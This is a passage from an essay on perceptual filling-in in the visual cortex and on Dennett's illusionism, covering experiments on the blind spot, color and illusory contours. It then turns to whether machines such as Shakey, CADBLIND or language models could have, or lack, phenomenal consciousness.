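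In his own commentary, De Weerd drew on new experiments from 1998 to argue that the slow part is the fading of the boundary between the hole and the texture. As long as the brain registers that boundary, the texture cannot spread into the hole, and once the boundary fades, the texture spreads in fast. This explains why brightness takes milliseconds and texture takes seconds. At the speed that Paradiso and Nakayama estimated, a signal would reach the middle of even De Weerd's largest hole in about 43 to 59 milliseconds, and it could travel 22° to 30° within Dennett's limit.

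The gradual climb in firing is consistent with this account, because a cell's firing could jump abruptly at a different moment on each trial and the average over many trials would still climb slowly. De Weerd called for recordings that compare firing with perception trial by trial in the same monkey. The slow inward creep that Ramachandran and Gregory's observers reported is harder for him to explain, unless the boundary breaks down gradually.

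Dennett's objection doesn't apply to the blind spot, where completion has no such delay. *A new taxonomy for perceptual filling-in* (2011) classifies it as an instant form and notes that it occurs throughout normal vision with one eye.

### The blind spot after 1998

In *Neural responses in the retinotopic representation of the blind spot* (2000), Hidehiko Komatsu and colleagues in Japan recorded from V1 in awake macaques, using stationary patches of different sizes instead of moving bars. Cells in the deeper layers of V1 responded to patches large enough to cover the blind spot, which people see as unbroken surfaces. Fiorani's result therefore can't be explained by anesthesia or the use of moving bars.

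The next experiment tied the firing more closely to what people see. Matsumoto and Komatsu (2005), in *Neural Responses in the Macaque V1 to Bar Stimuli With Various Lengths*, fixed one end of a bar outside the blind spot and varied the position of the other. To a human observer, the bar seems to stay the same length while its far end is inside the blind spot. Once that end emerges even slightly on the other side, the bar suddenly looks longer by the whole width of the spot. Some V1 cells in the monkeys sharply increased their firing at that point, although the retina received little extra stimulation. In *Bridging Gaps at V1*, Komatsu concluded that V1 cells without direct input from the retina respond during completion, and that their responses are related to the percept.

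Fiorani's group had mapped receptive fields by hand, so it was still unclear whether the signal has a spatial layout. Azzi, Gattass and colleagues (2015), in *Precise visuotopic organization of the blind spot representation in primate V1*, automated the mapping and made 781 recordings in four anesthetized capuchins. They swept a bar 30° long across the blind spot in eight directions and worked out each cell's receptive field from where the responses overlapped. To check whether stray light on nearby receptors was driving the cells, they also flashed small squares inside the blind spot. Seven electrodes in one monkey lay in or at the edge of the blind spot's part of V1. At different depths, these yielded 72 receptive fields with the long bars and only two with the squares, so stray light wasn't driving the cells.

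As the electrodes moved across this part of V1, the receptive fields moved across the blind spot in the same order. Azzi and colleagues then mapped the same cells through the other eye, which has receptors there, and found nearly the same positions. The average mismatch between the eyes was not significantly greater inside the blind spot than outside it. The receptive fields were larger, as expected if the cells were combining input from a wide area around the spot. So for bars, V1 has the signal that the strong sense of neural filling-in requires, at the right place on the map. A single label for the whole region would not produce receptive fields in this order. But the animals were unconscious, and there is no comparable map for plain colors.

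Results from human brain imaging differ. In *Highly accurate retinotopic maps of the physiological blind spot*, moving bars crossed the blind spot while a scanner measured activity in V1. No participant reported that a bar split in two, but the part of V1 that represents the blind spot did not respond, as an earlier imaging study had also found. The experimenters suggest that completion depends on areas beyond V1.

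These results may be compatible. A scanner pools the activity of a huge number of cells, and Fiorani found responses in only a fifth of the cells recorded. Komatsu's cells were mainly in the deep layers, and the cells that Azzi and colleagues recorded responded more strongly to the other eye. A weak signal from a minority of cells could easily disappear in the average. But the signal could also be weaker in people than in monkeys, or be a side effect of processing elsewhere. The recordings don't exclude either possibility.

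### Color, brightness and illusory figures

The evidence on color supports Dennett better. Von der Heydt, Howard Friedman and Hong Zhou (2003) trained monkeys to report color changes and showed them a disk inside a ring of another color. With steady fixation, the disk comes to look the same color as the ring. If the ring's color spread inward across the early visual maps, the color-sensitive cells inside the disk should have changed their firing as the disk's apparent color changed, but they kept responding to its real color. The responses of cells at the border weakened over a period consistent with the time that filling-in takes. This weakening fits De Weerd's account, but V1 and V2 did not show the fast spread that should follow it. Either the spread happens in a later area, or the brain assigns the ring's color to the whole region without any spread.

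Imaging studies have produced evidence for and against filling-in. Ming Meng, David Remus and Frank Tong (2005) showed people faint moving stripes above and below a blank gap, a display that makes people see ghostly stripes continue across the gap. Activity rose in the parts of V1 and V2 that represent the gap, regardless of where people directed their attention. When the experimenters made the ghostly stripes come and go by showing each eye a different image, the activity rose and fell with them.

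Frans Cornelissen and colleagues (2006) changed the apparent brightness or color of a surface by changing only its surroundings. They found no matching change in the parts of V1 or nearby visual maps that represent the surface. The responses they did find were consistent with edges affecting distant cells. They suggested that some cells described as responding to brightness, as in Rossi's cats, may instead be responding to distant edges. If so, one of the two supports for strong filling-in of brightness is much weaker than it looked in 1998.

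In 2025, Hyeyoung Shin, Hillel Adesnik and colleagues found a small group of V1 neurons in mice that responded to an illusory bar but not to the separate pieces of the image that produced it. When they used light to activate these neurons with no image present, V1 produced the activity pattern that the illusory bar normally evokes. So these neurons help create the representation of the illusory bar in V1, although the experiment doesn't show that the mice saw the bar.

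### Which hypothesis fits which kind of completion

The best evidence for ignoring comes from patients with brain damage. Some patients with damage to the parietal lobe neglect one side of space, and report a whole shape when part of it is missing on that side. Robin Walker and Jason Mattingley, whose work Pessoa and colleagues discuss, think these patients fail to notice the missing part. Patients who are blind in half of the visual field also report whole shapes, but their reports fit active filling-in better. At the natural blind spot, ignoring is now the least likely of the three hypotheses, because cells in the monkey visual cortex respond there and motion across the gap produces an aftereffect in people.

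Labeling is the most plausible account of how we perceive partly hidden objects. A brain area responds less when the thing it represents is repeated, and Weigelt, Singer and Muckli (2007) used this effect in *Separate cortical stages in amodal completion revealed by functional magnetic resonance adaptation* to test which areas treat a half-hidden shape as equivalent to the whole one. They found that early visual cortex, probably V1, processed the visible contours, while areas farther forward in the temporal lobe represented the completed shape. That is enough to explain how we perceive Dennett's dog behind the fence, though the firing that Fiorani found for half-hidden bars suggests that V1 is sometimes involved in completion. Labeling also fits the color that replaces a faded disk, at least in V1 and V2.

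The evidence for a signal laid out in space is strongest for illusory contours and for bars that cross the blind spot. When a texture fills a hole, a signal appears in V2 and V3, but nobody has traced its path across the cortical map. Whether brightness fills in this way remains in dispute. Masking experiments still favor a spreading signal, but Cornelissen's group looked for the filled-in surface in the early visual maps and didn't find it.

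## From filling-in to illusionism and AI

Dennett's 1998 concession was about the visual cortex. He and his critics also disagreed about what people get wrong, if anything, when they see a wall covered in Marilyns. Illusionists need an answer to this because they think people are mistaken about their own experience.

### Whether the wallpaper is an illusion

Dennett remarked that the Marilyns "seem to be in your mind, not just on the wall". Pessoa and colleagues objected that the portraits seem to be on the wall, which is where they are. A visitor does not sense the brain jumping to conclusions, but would not sense it painting portraits either, even if it were doing so.

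They thought Dennett had assumed that what a person sees is simply what the person's brain states represent, which they called the uniformity of content thesis. If that thesis is true, a person whose brain holds only a sketchy representation sees only a sketch. On their own view, seeing is something a whole animal does as it explores its surroundings, so what it sees depends on the surroundings as well as the brain. They also accused Dennett of relying on analytic isomorphism, since he seemed to doubt the visitor's experience merely because the brain held no matching pictures.

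Pessoa and colleagues found the same reasoning in research on how people miss changes. Rensink and colleagues (1996) alternated a picture of a natural scene with an altered copy, showing each for 240 milliseconds with a blank screen for 80 milliseconds in between. People found it very hard to notice large changes in which an object vanished, moved or changed color. Rensink, O'Regan and a colleague concluded that the impression of seeing a whole scene may be an illusion. Pessoa and colleagues accepted the results as evidence about memory and attention but did not accept this conclusion. They said that people have the impression of a stable, colorful world, not of a complete picture of it, and that this impression is mostly correct.

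Dennett replied that he agreed. He said that the room is full of identical Marilyns and that this is what the visitor sees. People go wrong, in his view, when they infer that their brains must contain all those portraits. He called this "a theorist's illusion" and said that everyone is a theorist. Pessoa and colleagues answered that his book had strongly suggested that the visitor doesn't really see all the Marilyns. Dennett's 1998 position is easier to defend, but it depends on what ordinary people believe about their brains. His evidence was that they are incredulous when they learn the truth.

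Some experiences of detail do misrepresent the world. In his commentary, Durgin says that after someone looks for about 30 seconds at a display with densely packed dots on one side, a new field of dots on that side seems to contain far fewer dots than an identical field on the other. Yet the person still seems to see every dot. Durgin suggests that the brain may represent density with a single number. In the blind spot demonstration, people also misperceive the page, seeing blank paper where there is a dot. But illusionists are concerned with mistakes about experience itself, like the visitor's belief in inner portraits.

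### Beliefs as the data

In his 1998 reply, Dennett said that the data for a science of vision are people's beliefs about their experience. He had already developed this idea into a method, called heterophenomenology, in *Consciousness Explained*. Experimenters record what a person says, transcribe it, and interpret the transcript as a statement of what the person believes. They can then describe how things seem to the person without deciding whether the person's account is true, just as a reader can say that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street without claiming that Holmes existed.

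The next step is to look for events in the brain that resemble what the person described. If the resemblance is close enough, the person was really talking about those events, and if it is slight, the person was sincere but wrong. The method is supposed to be neutral between these outcomes, and it is neutral when collecting reports. But realists, who think that phenomenal properties exist, will say that the data also include the pink that a person experiences. Dennett counts only the belief that something looks pink, so he leaves out what realists most want explained.

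### From pink to phenomenal properties

The path from filling-in to illusionism has three premises:

1. A brain can represent something as pink without containing anything pink.
2. Such representations and their effects can explain everything that people judge and say about their experience.
3. The only reason to posit phenomenal properties is to explain those judgments.

It follows that nobody needs to posit phenomenal properties.

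The examples of labels and bit maps support the claim that a brain can represent pink without anything pink inside it. The discovery of neural filling-in doesn't weaken this claim, and it isn't evidence for figment. If a signal for pink did spread across V1, it would consist of cells firing at many points on a map. That is still a code, like writing 97 at every point in the example of the pink square.

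Many realists, however, never believed in figment. The philosopher David Chalmers thinks that phenomenal properties are not physical, while Ned Block, also a philosopher, looks for them in the biology of the brain. Neither has to say that anything in the head is pink in the way a wall is, so the absence of inner paint doesn't refute them. Block complains in *What Is Dennett's Theory a Theory of?* that "consciousness" covers several different things, and that Dennett's theory is false of some of them and banal of others. A realist can similarly reply that it is banal to deny that the brain contains pink paint, but false to deny that experience has phenomenal pink.

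The premise that representations can explain all of people's judgments is still unproven. Researchers can explain some of what people report about the blind spot, but nobody can trace the whole path from the visual cortex to the sentence "it really does seem pink to me". Still, a realist can accept that brain processes will eventually explain why people say such things, a possibility Chalmers takes seriously.

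The main disagreement is over the third premise. Realists think they are directly aware of phenomenal properties and don't posit them to explain what people say. In *Quining Qualia*, Dennett says this awareness is supposed to be so secure that a person would know the qualities of their experience even if the entire universe were an illusion, but he denies that experiences have any such qualities.

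Showing that nobody needs to posit phenomenal properties also falls short of showing that they don't exist. Illusionists can argue that if brain processes fully explain people's judgments without any appeal to phenomenal properties, people would make the same judgments whether or not those properties existed, so the judgments are no evidence for them. This is a strong argument against someone whose only evidence is a judgment, but it won't persuade a realist who claims to be aware of the properties themselves.

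The British philosopher Keith Frankish, who set out illusionism under that name in 2016, often compares consciousness to life, as in PRISM's *Keith Frankish*, a summary of a podcast interview. People once thought living things needed a vital force, but biologists explained growth, inheritance and so on until there was nothing left for a vital force to explain. Frankish expects the same to happen with consciousness. The comparison assumes that consciousness, like life, is a set of functions. A realist will answer that biologists set out to explain what living things do, whereas the puzzle about pain is why it feels like anything.

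### Whether it can merely seem to hurt

Chalmers raised the most direct objection to illusionism in 2018. As *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) summarizes it, having an illusion of phenomenal consciousness is itself an experience. A straight stick half in water can look bent because its appearance is distinct from its actual shape. But someone who has the impression of being in pain is already having an experience of the kind that illusionists say does not exist.

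Illusionists reply that the illusion is a false representation, which does not need a felt quality of its own. A brain can represent motion without producing a moving picture, and by the same reasoning it can represent one of its own states as having a felt quality when the state has none. Illusionists don't deny that pain exists. Frankish says that pain grabs attention, makes an animal avoid things, and changes what it learns and remembers, and he asks what would be left to call pain without any of these effects.

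This reply shows that illusionism is consistent, but it gives people in pain little reason to believe illusionism. A realist can readily answer Frankish's question by pointing to the way pain hurts. Illusionists and realists can both accept all the recordings from the visual cortex, so more recordings of the same kind won't show which side is right.

### Shakey and CADBLIND

*Consciousness Explained* uses computers to show how a system could work with images without anything inside it looking at them. Its real example is Shakey, a robot that Nils Nilsson, Bertram Raphael and colleagues built at the Stanford Research Institute in the late 1960s. Shakey was a box on wheels with a television camera and a radio link to a large computer. Visitors could watch the camera's grainy picture of a box turn into a line drawing on a monitor. A program then classified the corners where lines met. A Y-shaped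 corner meant the object was a box, because a pyramid doesn't show one from any angle.

No part of Shakey looked at the monitor, and unplugging it made no difference to the robot. Dennett explains this with a simplified picture of 100 by 100 points, stored as a string of 10,000 digits, with 0 for dark and 1 for light. If a light region begins at column 41, the digits change from 0 to 1 at positions 41, 141, 241 and so on. A program can find the edge by searching for changes that repeat every 100 digits, without arranging the digits into a picture.

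Dennett then imagines a version of Shakey that can answer questions, and asks it how it tells boxes from pyramids. Its designers could let it describe its search through the digits. They could give it less access to its own workings, so that it reports drawing white lines around things in its "mind's eye". Or they could give it so little access that it can say only that some things look boxy. All three answers are true in their way. But the designers could also make it give an answer unrelated to how it works, such as that it carves shapes out of mental clay with an internal chisel.

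Shakey gives illusionists a simple model of how a system could come to describe inner pictures that it doesn't have. Its answer that some things just look boxy is also a little like what people say about the look of pink, which they can recognize but not analyze. But the model explains only what Shakey would say, so a realist can accept it for Shakey and deny that it covers everything about a person.

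Dennett's other example, CADBLIND, is an imaginary design system for blind engineers. An engineer asks whether a red X on one face of an object would be visible through a square hole in its front wall. In the first version, the Mark I, an ordinary design program draws the object on a screen, and a second machine points a camera at the screen. The second machine rotates the image and checks whether any red shows through the hole. The Mark II has no screen or camera. The design program sends the bit map to the second machine through a cable, with the shade of red coded as a number, such as 37, and the second machine searches for that number.

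The Mark II has no screen, but it can answer the same questions as the Mark I, because the camera in the Mark I turned the screen's real red light into a code before the second machine could use it. The Mark III also replaces some of the bit map with labels. If the design program already has the information that a patch is a shadow, it would be wasteful to draw the shadow just so the second machine can identify it.

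Dennett thinks that human imagery uses a mixture of image-like arrays and labels. An array can help one part of a system find patterns in information from another part, much as a graph helps a reader. To test the limits of human imagery, he asks readers to imagine a three-by-three grid with GAS, OIL and DRY written down the columns. The words across the rows, GOD, AIR and SLY, are obvious on paper, but most people find them hard to read off in their heads. A system with a full bit map would have no trouble.

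Dennett used CADBLIND to argue that a system can inspect its own images without an inner viewer, so people's ability to do so is no reason to believe in a Cartesian theater. He acknowledged that this doesn't prove the human brain has no such theater.

### What a machine would lack

There is nothing red in the brain of a person looking at a ripe tomato, so a computer's representation of the tomato as a list of numbers is no worse than the person's for lacking redness. Dennett (1994) asked the broader question of whether a robot made of chips, wires, motors and cameras would have to lack "some special ingredient" of consciousness. The first reason he listed for thinking so was old-fashioned dualism, the view that consciousness requires immaterial mind-stuff.

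One must also accept illusionism to conclude that the computer isn't missing anything by having no phenomenal qualities. If realists are right, the human observer has phenomenal redness, which is not paint, and the computer may not have it. If illusionists are right, neither has it, and any important difference between them must lie elsewhere. Such differences could still be large, since a person's response to red affects attention, memory, mood and action, whereas the number 37 in CADBLIND leads only to an answer about a hole.

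The argument gives no reason to think that any machine is conscious, and Dennett says outright that he isn't claiming CADBLIND is. The argument also doesn't imply that a machine has the illusion of being conscious. To have that illusion, a system would have to represent its own internal states as having felt qualities. CADBLIND represents a red X but doesn't represent anything about how it does so.

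### Illusionists and critics on current AI

Frankish doesn't think that large language models are conscious. According to PRISM, he calls them a red herring, because their interactions with the world are "impoverished" and fluent talk is not a reliable sign of experience. In *Can we have real conversations with AI?*, he compares them to a chess computer, which responds to each move but doesn't otherwise care about the game. He suggests that researchers begin with simple agents that have to survive in a changing environment, then add more complex functions. "Focus on the functions and let consciousness look after itself", he says. His criticism of language models applies to a particular kind of system, and has less force against one that also sees through cameras and controls a body.

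It is hard to tell from conversation whether a language model has the illusion of consciousness. A model that learned from human writing could talk about its inner life without monitoring its own states, like the Shakey that talks about mental clay. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore tests whether models can report on their internal states. It says that the results might be evidence of access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning and report, but do not directly address phenomenal consciousness. Block, who introduced this distinction, would say that the more important question is still open. An illusionist would say that neither models nor people have phenomenal consciousness, and would ask instead whether a model represents its own states as phenomenal.

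*From cacophony to hierarchy* proposes a way to assess AI systems for consciousness and discusses illusionism along with Chalmers's objection. To address the practical question about AI, it uses scientific theories that link brain mechanisms to experience. An illusionist could use many of the same theories, but would take them to explain why people believe they have phenomenal properties.

*Now You See It, Now You Don't* (Simmons, 2026) applies illusionism directly to machines. On the strong version, a machine's introspection seems phenomenally conscious but isn't. On a weak version, machine consciousness exists but some of its apparent properties are illusory. Simmons is more concerned with people's illusions about machines. According to Simmons, technology executives and the neuroscientist Anil Seth say that the apparent consciousness of today's AI is an illusion. This claim is about the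 people who use these systems, and someone who makes it can still believe that people have phenomenal properties.

Simmons argues that if a theory identifies consciousness with a pattern of computation, it must also explain why some machines only appear conscious. Otherwise, a skeptic can say that the pattern makes a system appear conscious without making it conscious. This demand is reasonable if it means distinguishing a system with rich functions from one that merely talks well. But if the skeptic wants proof of real phenomenal properties, an illusionist will reply that no human brain could provide it either.

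Some critics think illusionism has unacceptable ethical consequences because they take it to deny consciousness itself. In *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, Frankish (2024) answers that illusionists deny only the phenomenal properties traditionally thought to make experience conscious. In the PRISM interview, he says that a system deserves moral concern if it has interests of its own, for example because it maintains itself and things can go well or badly for it. An animal can suffer harm without thinking of its pain as a private inner quality, so he considers the illusion irrelevant to whether an AI system deserves concern. François Kammerer, another illusionist, also denies that moral status depends on phenomenal consciousness.

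*Building Conscious\* AI*, a forum post from September 2025, focuses more on the illusion. It uses "consciousness\*" to mean the cognitive processes that trick people into thinking they have phenomenal consciousness. The post suggests that these processes matter less morally than phenomenal consciousness is supposed to, but have more effect on how a system thinks. If so, whether an AI system has the illusion could matter for alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), even if it matters less for how people should treat the system.
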